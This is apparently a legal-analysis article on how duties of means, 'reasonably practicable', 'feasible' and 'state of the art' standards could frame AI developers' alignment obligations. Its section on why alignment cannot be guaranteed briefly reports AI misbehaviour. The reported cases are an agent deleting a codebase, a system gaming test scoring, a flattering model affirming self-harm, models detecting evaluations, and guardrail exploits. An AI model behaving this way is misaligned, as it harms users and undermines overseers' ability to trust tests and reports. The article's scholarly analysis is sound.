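# "So far as reasonably practicable" and state-of-the-art duties as templates for AI alignment obligations

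## Legal duties of means and the problem of AI alignment

Many legal duties require people to reduce a risk as far as current practice allows, but not to guarantee that no harm will follow. A British employer must protect its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". A refinery in the European Union must use the best available techniques to limit its pollution. Lawyers in civil-law countries such as France and Belgium call this kind of duty a duty of means. A person meets it by making a defined effort, even if harm follows. The opposite is a duty of result, which a person breaks if the required outcome does not occur, whatever effort they made.

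The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to place safety obligations on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a model will do what its makers intend. These companies can meet a duty of means but cannot promise to meet a duty of result. Whether they have met a duty of means depends on how much effort counts as enough.

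### The surgeon and the carrier

As the Paris law professor Mireille Bacache explains, a doctor in France undertakes to give conscientious and attentive care in line with established science, and a patient who sues after a failed treatment has to prove that the doctor was at fault. A surgeon who operates on a damaged knee, for example, does not promise that the patient will walk without pain afterwards. French courts have taken this view of doctors since the Mercier ruling of 20 May 1936. A carrier who accepts a parcel has a stricter duty. The sender has to prove only that the parcel never arrived, and the carrier pays unless it can prove that an outside cause prevented delivery.

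In a 1925 treatise, the French jurist René Demogue distinguished *obligations de moyens* (duties of means) from *obligations de résultat* (duties of result). The Napoleonic Code does not use these terms, but two of its articles appear to contradict each other, as Colson (2024) recounts in *Le point sur les obligations de moyens et de résultat*. Under article 1137, people who owed a duty could escape liability by showing that they had been diligent. Under article 1147, diligence was not enough, and they had to prove an outside cause. Scholars reconciled the articles by applying the first to duties of means and the second to duties of result, and Belgium's Court of Cassation adopted their solution. The Belgian legislature has since written it into article 5.72 of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2023. The article defines a duty of means as a duty to take all the care of a prudent and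 reasonable person to reach a certain result, and it requires the claimant to prove fault. For a duty of result, the article presumes fault if the result is not achieved, and only *force majeure* (roughly, an overwhelming outside event) rebuts the presumption.

Whether a duty is classed as one of means or of result therefore largely determines who has to prove what. It also determines who bears the loss when nobody can establish why the harm happened, which is the patient under a duty of means and the carrier under a duty of result. This second effect may matter most for AI, because even its makers often cannot explain its failures.

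One person can owe both a duty of means and a duty of result in the same job. Colson gives the examples of a surgeon, who must operate on the correct knee but owes only care in healing it, and a lawyer, who must file on time but does not promise to win the case. The two duties in each example differ in how far the outcome depends on chance, and courts tend to find a duty of means where the outcome is uncertain even for someone competent. But the wording of the statute and the intention of the parties come first, and courts also consider whether the person owed the duty played an active or a passive part, which side is better placed to prove what went wrong, whether the person who owes the duty is a professional, and whether failure is likely to cause bodily injury.

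Colson sets out six grades of duty, from a lightened duty of means up to a guarantee, which admits no excuse. One of the middle grades is the attenuated duty of result, under which the claimant shows that the result was not achieved, and the other side can still avoid liability by proving that it committed no fault. The scheme developed in contract law, but courts also apply it where the parties have no contract. A Belgian court, for example, held that a hospital owes a duty of means to let people move about its premises safely. This makes the scheme usable for AI, since many of the people a model might harm will have no contract with its developer.

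### Three templates

British safety law supplies the first model for an AI duty. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to keep their employees safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and imposes a parallel duty towards members of the public whom their business may endanger. Safety lawyers shorten the phrase to SFAIRP, while risk specialists call the level of risk that the duty requires ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost far outweighs the risk it would remove. The duty lasts as long as the work does, and because exposing people to the risk is itself the offence, inspectors and prosecutors can act before anyone is injured. They often act after an injury, however, and the court then considers what the employer could have done beforehand. The accused employer has to prove that it could not reasonably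 have done more, which makes this duty closer to Colson's attenuated duty of result than to the surgeon's duty of care.

In environmental law, officials make the main judgement before a plant starts up. The operator of a large industrial plant in the EU needs a permit, and the authority that grants it bases the conditions on best available techniques (BAT), meaning the most effective techniques that are usable at industrial scale under viable conditions. The operator answers to that authority, which acts for the public at large. Officials inspect the plant while it runs and revisit the permit when the EU updates its account of the best techniques. Once the permit contains a numerical emission limit, the operator has to stay below it, and good intentions do not excuse exceeding it. Officials use a standard of effort to choose the limit, but the limit then binds much like a duty of result.

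Product liability applies after somebody has been hurt. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a producer pays for the damage that a defective product causes, and the injured person need not prove fault. Most member states allow a development-risks defence, under which the producer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is an exception to liability rather than a duty, but it gives a producer that hopes to rely on it a reason to keep up with scientific and technical knowledge. A new directive, which expressly covers software, replaces the 1985 one for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

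### Why nobody can yet guarantee alignment

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims and respects the limits that its developers or society intend. Misalignment is a failure to do so. In July 2025, for example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, deleted a software company's entire codebase, which nobody had wanted. Casper and Mindermann (2026) report the incident in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which more than 100 people from companies, governments and universities in 13 countries contributed. Casper and Mindermann also point out that researchers use the word "alignment" in several incompatible ways. Some definitions refer to a system's goals and values, but scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals or values, if any, today's models have. In practice, most research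 therefore has the narrower aim of making the system behave as intended. This suits lawyers well enough, since a court can examine behaviour, though only behaviour that somebody has observed.

The difficulty starts with how developers make these models. In ordinary software, a programmer writes instructions that an inspector can in principle read. A modern AI model is a very large network of simple connected units. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes mistakes, and repeats this over huge amounts of data. The model's behaviour results from this process, so the code contains no line saying "do not deceive the user" that an auditor could check.

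Training also rewards what the developer measured, which may not be what the developer wanted. A chatbot rewarded for answers that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. Casper and Mindermann cite a documented case in which a system looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

Developers test their models before release and find many problems, but users bring situations that the testers did not try. The worst behaviour found in testing is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that the model can do. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect that a version of GPT-4o had become excessively flattering, to the point of affirming some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Deliberate attacks expose further failures. One large competition produced over 60,000 successful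 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems then in commercial use. Casper and Mindermann conclude that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

Some recent AI models can tell a test from real use and respond differently in each. Safety inspectors in other industries rarely face this problem, since a boiler works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. When the evaluation company Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model said it seemed to be in a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. How well future models will be able to spot a well-designed test is an open question, but a clean test record can already mean either that a model is aligned or that it recognized the test, which makes it harder to judge whether a legal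 duty has been met.

Existing methods make misbehaviour rarer but do not reliably prevent it. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers have made it much harder to break through a model's safeguards, but skilled attackers still consistently succeed. Bengio and colleagues write that current techniques reduce failure rates, "but not to the level required in many high-stakes settings". They are referring to errors such as invented facts and faulty code, not to misalignment as a whole.

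The large international assessments share that judgement. The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, and UN News (2026) quoted the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, on "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour". The assessments are not fully independent of one another, however, since Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and sat on the steering committee in Singapore. The judgement is more persuasive because the Singapore contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who took part as individuals but have no obvious motive to understate what their employers' methods can do.

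### Misalignment in the EU Code of Practice

European law already addresses the problem. The EU AI Act imposes extra obligations on companies that develop general-purpose models with systemic risk and place them on the market. Systemic risk here means large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. These companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in 2025. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which they expected to concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

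Providers that sign the Code promise to look for systemic risks, and an appendix lists what they should consider. Its list of harmful tendencies a model may have begins with "misalignment with human intent", followed by misalignment with human values. A separate list contains four specified systemic risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and includes misalignment among its possible causes. It also lists a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated as a source of risk, and signatories undertake to test in ways that minimise the chance of a model deceiving its testers.

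The Code's lists treat misalignment as a source of risk, a factor that might lead to harm, and a provider does not break its commitments merely because its model has a misaligned tendency. The provider has to identify the resulting risk, analyse it, decide whether it is acceptable under criteria set beforehand, and take further measures if it is not. Most of this is worded as a duty of means. The Code might impose something stricter through its definition of the state of the art and through what it requires of a provider when the risk remains unacceptable.

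On the criterion of chance, a civil-law judge would surely agree that alignment calls for a duty of means, since the developer is far more like the surgeon treating the knee than the carrier with the parcel. But several of Colson's other criteria favour a duty of result. AI developers are professionals, they hold nearly all the evidence about what went wrong, their models might cause bodily injury, and the member of the public whom a model harms may have played no part at all. The attenuated duty of result, with the burden of proof on the developer, looks like a natural compromise and is close to the duty British employers already have.

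A duty of means would still demand something of AI developers. Casper and Mindermann report that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, so a developer could be found to have done too little without anyone having to settle what perfect alignment would take. Cases are harder when the developer has used every available method. The French doctor's care can be judged against established science, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus that could serve as the standard for the most advanced AI. It adds that some emerging safety practices do not fit, or may even undermine, established risk management frameworks. A surgeon who has taken all proper care may also go ahead with a dangerous operation, because the patient has agreed to the risk and would usually be worse off without treatment. The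 public has given AI developers no such consent. This leaves open what a duty of means requires when using every available method may not be enough.

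## How far each legal wording reaches

Two statutes can both require a company to reduce a risk as far as it can, yet require very different amounts of effort. The difference often lies in a single word or phrase, such as "practicable", "feasible" or "state of the art". A reader can work out most of what such a phrase requires in a new law by asking whether cost counts, whose knowledge sets the standard, and whether the method must already be in use. All three questions are awkward for AI alignment, where a promising method may be expensive, only months old and known to only a few laboratories.

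### The English scale

English law has four main wordings. From strictest to most lenient, they are physically possible, practicable, reasonably practicable and reasonable care.

A duty to do everything physically possible would cover any precaution that the laws of nature allow, whatever its cost and even if nobody had thought of it. Nobody could be sure of complying with such a duty, so "everything physically possible" is more useful as a benchmark than as a legal duty.

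Whether a measure is "practicable" depends on current knowledge but not on cost. In *Adsett v K & L Steel Founders and Engineers Ltd*, reported in 1953, an employer with a duty to deal with dust and fumes argued that it had installed an extractor as soon as anyone thought of one. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable. A measure becomes practicable only once it is known, especially to experts, so that the industry can apply it. An employer can therefore plead ignorance of a measure if the experts of the day did not know about it either. Once the measure is practicable, the employer must adopt it, however expensive or inconvenient it is.

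A legislature can give "practicable" a different reach. Queensland's Workplace Health and Safety Act 1989 excused employers where it was not "practicable" to ensure safety, but according to a ruling published by Queensland Judgments, the Act made the degree of risk relevant as well as the state of knowledge. An employer there could presumably argue that a risk was too slight to justify the precaution, whereas *Adsett* leaves little room for that argument. If a new AI statute uses "practicable", the statute's own definition, if it has one, is a better starting point than the old cases.

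The word "reasonably" allows an employer to weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk. The classic definition comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which McDonald (2007) quotes at length in *Being reasonable*. Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". An employer may omit a precaution only if its cost in money, time and trouble far outweighs the risk, an imbalance Asquith called "gross disproportion". The employer must weigh the two before any accident happens. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty’s Inspector of Factories* (1990), the House of Lords named the same two factors, the foreseeable risk of injury and the cost of prevention.

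Whether the method must already be in use is less clear. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives its staff guidance on this in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Inspectors normally compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice. They should not assume that a high standard is reasonably practicable just because a few organisations have adopted it, or enforce that standard until HSE has evaluated and accepted it as good practice. A new technology, however, may have no relevant good practice. The employer must then follow whatever good practice does apply and consider what further measures it can take, with the presumption that it will take them.

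These two instructions conflict for the most advanced AI, because almost every alignment technique is used by only a few organisations. The instruction about new technology seems to fit better, because inspectors who waited for good practice to become established might have nothing to enforce while the risk was least understood. HSE's guide directs its inspectors but does not bind the courts, so a judge could find a technique reasonably practicable before HSE had recognised it.

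Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and the claimant has to prove that the defendant fell short of it. Brightmine's *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd* summarises the leading statement of an employer's duty, which dates from 1968. An employer that follows a recognised practice usually meets the duty, unless the practice is clearly bad. It must also keep up with new findings about the risks and act on them without undue delay. As under "reasonably practicable", the employer has to weigh the risk, but the weighing doesn't favour safety as strongly.

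The *Stokes* ruling added that an employer with greater than average knowledge of the risks might have to take more than average precautions. Under this rule, a laboratory that discovers a dangerous tendency in its own model could not defend itself by pointing to what its less informed competitors do. The rule also favours companies that never investigate, because they have less knowledge to answer for, although the duty to keep up with developments limits this advantage.

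### "Feasible" in American workplace law

In American law, cost can be relevant to a safety standard without being weighed against benefits. The leading authority is the US Supreme Court's decision in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor, when setting a standard for toxic materials or harmful physical agents, to choose the one that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health.

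In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited cotton dust in the air of textile mills. Breathing the dust causes byssinosis, or "brown lung". By the estimates before the court, at least 35,000 working and retired mill workers, one in twelve, had the most disabling form of the disease. OSHA estimated that the limit would cost the industry $656.5 million. The manufacturers argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between that cost and the benefits.

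The court rejected the argument by five votes to three. It consulted dictionaries and concluded that "feasible" means "capable of being done". In its view, Congress had already struck the balance by placing workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable. The court gave the example of an industry that could reach a limit of 500 micrograms of dust per cubic metre when weighing costs and benefits pointed to a limit of 1,000. An agency that had to weigh them would have to choose the weaker limit, and the words "to the extent feasible" would have no effect.

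Cost still mattered at the extreme, because the court accepted that a standard had to be economically as well as technologically achievable. It quoted an earlier ruling that Congress did not seem to have wanted to protect employees "by putting their employers out of business". It also pointed to American water pollution law, under which officials compare the total cost with the reduction in pollution for one set of limits, but consider the total cost without comparing it with the benefits for another. If a drafter writes only that a developer must "take account of cost", it is unclear which test applies.

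Even the most protective standard that is feasible can leave a good deal of harm. One study that OSHA relied on found that, at 500 micrograms of cotton dust per cubic metre of air, a quarter of workers had at least the mildest grade of byssinosis. It predicted that 12.7% would still have the disease at the new limit of 200.

The ruling is narrower than its language suggests, because the court left open whether other kinds of safety standard might require weighing costs and benefits. But its interpretation had effects beyond new standards. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to OSHA's citations, had held in the 1970s that deciding whether controls were economically feasible meant weighing all the relevant costs and benefits. OSHRC's *Sun Ship Inc* (1982) notes that the Supreme Court had since read "feasible" in a way that rules out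 such weighing. An American judge who found "feasible" undefined in an AI statute would probably start from the cotton dust case, even though an AI model is not a toxic material.

### The European challenge to "reasonably practicable"

The 1989 Framework Directive obliges employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Commission complained to the European Court of Justice that Britain had weakened this duty by adding "so far as is reasonably practicable", which lets employers take cost into account.

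The Commission read the directive as making the employer responsible for any harmful event at work, even without negligence, except in cases of *force majeure*. It cited the directive's preamble, under which safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". It also cited the drafting history, in which the British and Irish delegations had asked for the words "reasonably practicable" and the other governments had refused.

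Britain replied that the directive did not impose a duty of result, despite its absolute wording. It said its own law made employers automatically criminally liable, subject to one narrow defence, which the courts applied objectively and without regard to the employer's finances. If that is right, a struggling AI start-up could not claim a lighter duty than a rich laboratory whose model posed the same risk.

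The court dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive states a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, so member states did not have to make employers liable without fault. The drafting history proved little, since the British and Irish proposal was meant to solve a particular problem in common-law countries, where courts read statutes literally and might have enforced an absolute duty as written. The Commission had also conceded that employers need not remove all risk from the workplace and could leave very small risks alone. It had to prove the breach, but it had not explained clearly enough what the duty required short of removing all risk.

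The judges therefore never held that weighing cost was compatible with the directive. Stewart (2007), a Scottish commentator, complained in *The Oracle has spoken* of the judgment's "more than usually Delphic obscurity". Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the court before it ruled, had been much clearer. McDonald reports that Mengozzi thought the Commission should lose because the directive did not require strict liability, but that he also thought the British test was incompatible with the directive. In his view, the test should be whether it was "technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk", and employers should not weigh the cost against the harm. McDonald expected the Commission to win if it returned with that argument.

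ETUI-REHS, the European trade unions' research institute, also raised a moral objection. It argued that letting an employer skip a precaution because of its cost assumes that a human life has a price, above which it is no longer worth protecting. The objection has force, but a test of technical feasibility alone doesn't set a clear limit on how many precautions to require. HSE warns its inspectors against demanding one barrier after another merely because each is possible. It is always technically feasible for an AI developer to test a model for another month, or not to release it at all.

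Britain has since left the EU, so the Commission can no longer bring the second case that McDonald expected. Ireland is still a member and uses the same phrase in its safety law, so the question remains open there.

### The three German formulas

German law is more explicit about whose knowledge counts and whether anyone must have used the method. The main source is a dispute about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. On 18 December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the plant, a fast breeder designed to produce more fuel than it consumes. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the permit revoked.

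The German case *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) began with a farmer's challenge to the licence for a fast breeder reactor. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A local court dismissed the farmer's claim, but a higher administrative court worried about the dangers of producing and recycling plutonium and thought parliament should have laid down more concrete criteria for fast breeders. It sent the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the Act and described three ways a legislature can tie a safety duty to technical progress.

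The least demanding wording refers to "generally recognised technical rules". Officials and judges then need only find out what most practising technicians think, which is fairly easy, but the standard lags behind new developments. Heselhaus (2024) adds that such a rule must also have proved itself in practice, in *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office. Lawyers disagree about whether a bare majority of experts is enough. The formula is common in construction law, where established rules for structural stability already give enough safety and the newest methods are not urgently needed.

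A law can instead refer to the "state of the art". A method can then become compulsory much sooner, because it does not need general recognition. However, officials can no longer simply follow the majority of experts. They have to work through the experts' disagreements and establish the facts themselves. According to Heselhaus, the method must be suitable for practical use, so it must have succeeded at least once, but it need not be widely used. German law has no general rule on whether a pilot plant is enough, whether a company in the same industry must have used the method, or whether use abroad counts. Some statutes settle these questions for their own field.

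The Atomic Energy Act goes furthest, by referring to existing scientific knowledge. The operator must take the precautions that are necessary according to the latest science, even if no plant has ever used them, and the authority must refuse the licence if engineers cannot yet build them. When expert reports conflict, officials can hardly avoid taking a side in the scientific dispute. Heselhaus notes that this standard excludes economic viability and that German law reserves the standard for serious threats to life and health, as in nuclear power, the release of genetically modified organisms and medicine.

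The role of cost is less clear in the middle formula, "state of the art". German environmental lawyers long held that the state of the art was a purely technical matter and that the constitution protected companies only against unbearable burdens. In 2001 Germany rewrote the definition in its main emissions law to fit the EU's "best available techniques", and officials must now consider whether the effort is proportionate to the benefit. Heselhaus doubts that cost was ever really excluded, because officials used to rely on published technical instructions whose drafters had consulted industry.

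The law can also require more than the state of the art. In 2015 the Federal Administrative Court held that officials could order a chicken farm near houses to treat its exhaust air, even if this went beyond the state of the art and made the farm unprofitable. The risk to the neighbours' health justified the order. Heselhaus concludes that the meaning of "state of the art" depends on the provision in which it appears, and finds several variants of the phrase within one EU regulation on medical devices.

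The constitutional objection in *Kalkar* was that such open wording left too much to officials, because the German constitution requires parliament to make the essential decisions itself, especially where basic rights are at stake. The judges replied that parliament had done so when it chose to allow nuclear power and set the conditions for a licence. They said open wording gave citizens a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights", because the required level of safety would rise with knowledge. In their view, fixed rules would hold back technical development and, with it, safety. They also considered the authorities better placed than parliament to reassess the risks continually.

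The judges admitted that the open wording left officials and courts to supply the detail that parliament had omitted, and that the public had to tolerate some legal uncertainty. The Act allowed a licence even when nobody could exclude future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of damage had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower it had to be. If later developments undermined parliament's original decision, the constitution might require parliament to reconsider it.

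Much of this reasoning carries over to AI, where a list of required techniques could be out of date within months. But the German judges relied on an authority that examined each reactor before it ran and had the expertise to decide between competing scientific views. Without such an authority, open wording leaves the company that would have to pay for compliance to make the first judgement about what the science requires.

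### One technique under every wording

Suppose a laboratory published a costly alignment technique last month and reported that it worked on one of its own models. Nobody else has used it yet. Does another developer have to adopt it?

Publication settles much of the question about knowledge, since the other developer's experts can read the paper. Whether one trial is enough is harder to say, because a technique that works on one model may fail on another. The answers below assume that the other developer can apply the technique and that it has a real prospect of reducing a serious risk. They also apply wordings from workplace and nuclear law to AI by analogy, so a court might well disagree where the answer is less clear.

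| Wording | Does cost count? | Whose knowledge sets the bar? | Must the method be in use? | Must the other developer adopt the technique? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | No | Nobody's | No | Yes, and in theory even before publication |
| Practicable (*Adsett*) | No | Experts' | No, but the industry must be able to apply it | Probably |
| Reasonably practicable | Yes, with a tilt towards safety | A judge's objective view of the foreseeable risk | No, though inspectors start from recognised good practice | Yes, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk |
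| Reasonable care | Yes | A prudent developer's, or its own if it knows more | Usually, since recognised practice is normally enough | Probably not yet, unless it knows of a special danger in its model |
| Feasible (*Donovan*) | Only if the industry could not bear it | The regulator's, on the best available evidence | Not necessarily | Only once the regulator writes it into a standard |
| Technically feasible (Mengozzi) | No | Unsettled | Not necessarily | Probably |
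| Generally recognised technical rules | Indirectly | Most practitioners' | Yes, widely | No |
| State of the art (Germany) | Depends on the statute | Leading specialists' | At least one success, perhaps only in a trial | Arguably, if the laboratory's own trial counts |
| Existing scientific knowledge | Hardly at all | The latest science, even if experts disagree | No | Yes, if the latest science considers it necessary |

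## How a "reasonably practicable" assessment is made

In 1949 the Court of Appeal told employers to weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk. Regulators have since added a sequence of steps to follow and some rules of thumb. A 2025 government review found that the nuclear industry had become far too cautious in applying them, and ministers are now trying to correct this.

### The mine roadway

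*Edwards v National Coal Board*, decided in 1949, concerned a miner who died when the structure supporting an underground roadway gave way. His widow sued the Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines. According to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave a mine owner an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

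The Board argued that shoring up every roadway in all its mines would cost too much. But only some of the roadways needed it, and the Board lost because it had not compared the risk with the cost for those. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner who relies on gross disproportion must make a "computation" of the risk and the sacrifice, and must prove the result.

An employer has to assess each precaution for the specific place where it would be used, since almost any precaution looks unaffordable when its cost is multiplied across an industry. The employer also needs to keep a record of the assessment, because even in a criminal trial it has to persuade the court that it did everything reasonably practicable.

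The requirement that disproportion be "gross" has weaker support in law than most guidance suggests. The economist John Fingleton found the case law inconsistent in the government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. The test in one early judgment was only whether the time, trouble and expense were disproportionate to the risk. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), Lord Mance of the Supreme Court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute (also quoted in the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*). Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding, and regulators still expect the disproportion to be gross.

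### The order of work

HSE's guide for its inspectors distinguishes a hazard, such as water on a staircase, from the risk, which combines the likelihood that somebody will slip with the severity of the injury. An assessment starts with a list of hazards and the people they might harm. The employer has to consider only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within its control or influence, according to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors.

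The employer then applies established good practice, and in most workplaces it can stop there. It may use another method if it can show that the method controls the risk at least as well. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight in court, followed by regulators' published guidance, then other written standards and finally the unwritten customs of an industry. ONR adds that "good" means good enough to satisfy the law, and that inspectors should not normally ask for best practice.

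Where good practice doesn't settle the matter, the employer asks what more it could do and why it shouldn't do it. ONR wants the list of further measures to begin with the safest option. Replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with a non-flammable one is better than storing less of the flammable fluid, and a physical safeguard is better than a written procedure that staff may forget. The list should include partial measures, since part of an expensive upgrade may be reasonably practicable when the whole is not.

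The employer estimates how much risk each measure would remove and how much it would cost, and can often do so without figures. A cheap measure that removes a large risk is plainly required, while a very expensive one that barely reduces risk is probably not. HSE reserves formal cost-benefit analysis for harder cases, often in high-hazard industries or where a new technology could have serious consequences. Even then, the employer cannot rely on the analysis alone or use it to justify falling below good practice.

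The employer then applies the test of gross disproportion to each measure on the list. It has to repeat the assessment from time to time as techniques and knowledge change. The owner of an old plant may not have to bring it up to modern standards. ONR may accept a short remaining life as a reason for not upgrading, typically when the plant is certain to close within ten years. Controls can also be relaxed if sound evidence shows that a hazard is much less dangerous than people thought.

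### The arithmetic

When an employer does use figures, the test comes down to one line:

**Omit the measure only if C ÷ B is greater than D.**

C is the cost of the measure, B is the money value of the harm it should prevent, and D is the disproportion factor. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets D at 1. Under the "reasonably practicable" test, D is usually greater than 1, so a company may have to take a precaution even when C is greater than B.

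The cost of a measure includes equipment, installation and training, as well as profit lost while the plant is shut. If the plant was going to close for maintenance anyway, only the extra days count. Savings, such as avoided damage to the plant, reduce the cost. ONR ignores whether the company can afford the measure. Fingleton notes that the test does not explicitly count an activity's wider benefits to society.

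To estimate the benefit, the company multiplies the reduction in the probability of an accident by the number of deaths the accident would cause and by the official value of preventing a fatality. It then adds the value of other harm avoided, such as injuries and evacuation. The official value is what society will pay for many small reductions in risk that together should prevent one death, not the price of a particular person's life. The Treasury gives a figure in its Green Book, the manual for appraising public spending. Fingleton calculated that a £100 million tunnel protecting 300 bats from the HS2 railway had cost over £300,000 per bat, a sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life, which implies that the Treasury's value is about £1.8 million to £2 million. The value rises with national income per head, so a real assessment should use the latest figure.

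The disproportion factor is the least certain of the three. HSE says in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and HSE has no formula either. Its rules of thumb date from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was high. Fingleton reports that the nuclear industry in practice uses 10 at the top of the tolerable range and 1 at the bottom.

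Some of HSE's illustrations leave out the probability of the accident. For example, HSE calls it obviously proportionate to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. That is true if the explosion would otherwise happen. If it is only possible, then at £2 million per life and a factor of 10, the spending is required only if it removes at least a 1 in 3,000 chance of the explosion over the life of the measure.

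### Tolerable and intolerable risks

The size of the disproportion factor depends partly on the size of the initial risk, which HSE has a framework for judging. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk from nuclear power stations that workers and the public should tolerate. HSE did so, and in 2001 its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to other industries.

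The framework has three bands. HSE regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, as unacceptable in ordinary circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for either group. A risk between these levels is tolerable if the employer has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The consultancy Risktec explains that HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because miners, quarry workers, demolition workers and deep-sea fishermen faced roughly that risk. Risktec considers the limit quite lenient for oil and gas installations. Nicholls points out that the limits cover all hazards together, so a company that checks a single type of accident has to set a lower target for it.

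Limits on individual risk can allow too high a chance of a disaster. Suppose a plant stands beside a town of 10,000 people and has a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 of them. The average resident's risk is only about 1 in 800,000 a year, close to the broadly acceptable level. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for risk to society as a whole. Under it, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, so the plant fails.

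A company cannot prove that it has met its legal duty by pointing to one of these bands. ONR stresses that the duty applies whatever the size of the risk. A company with a broadly acceptable risk may still be breaking the law if it has ignored a cheap precaution, although inspectors are unlikely to pursue the breach. A company may also have done everything reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable risk.

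### A solvent tank

Suppose a small factory stores solvent in a tank and already follows good practice. Eight operators share the shifts, with two always on duty beside the tank, and an explosion would kill both. The factory's engineer estimates the chance of an explosion at 1 in 2,000 a year. Each operator is there a quarter of the time, and so has a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying this way each year. That risk is within the tolerable band, at least before the factory counts its other hazards.

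An automatic shut-off valve would reduce the chance of an explosion to 1 in 10,000 a year. It would cost £100,000, including lost production, and last 20 years.

- **Benefit:** The valve removes a 4 in 10,000 chance each year of two deaths. At £2 million per death, that is worth £1,600 a year. Over 20 years it comes to about £27,500, using the 1.5% discount rate that HSE gives for safety benefits.
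- **Cost:** An explosion would also destroy £5 million of equipment, so the valve saves an average of £2,000 a year in damage, or about £28,400 over 20 years at the ordinary 3.5% rate. Subtracting this from the price leaves a net cost of about £71,600.
- **Ratio:** The net cost is 2.6 times the benefit.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve, but with a factor of 3 for workers the factory has to install it. The result depends heavily on the engineer's estimates. If both accident frequencies were half as high, the ratio would be above 6 and the factory could leave the valve out. HSE therefore expects companies to test how much the result changes with the assumptions, particularly when they use the figures to argue against a precaution. A factory can base its estimates on the accident records of similar tanks, but an AI developer has no such records for a new kind of model.

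### Fingleton's case against the nuclear industry

One chapter of Fingleton's November 2025 review deals with safety assessments in detail. It concludes that companies and regulators concentrate on the words "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable", so the test sometimes requires ever lower risks for negligible benefit.

One of Fingleton's examples is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. The company added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Some inspectors also objected to the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different reactor. One proposed alternative required a 230-metre ramp. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, but answering the objection had taken a good deal of time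 and money.

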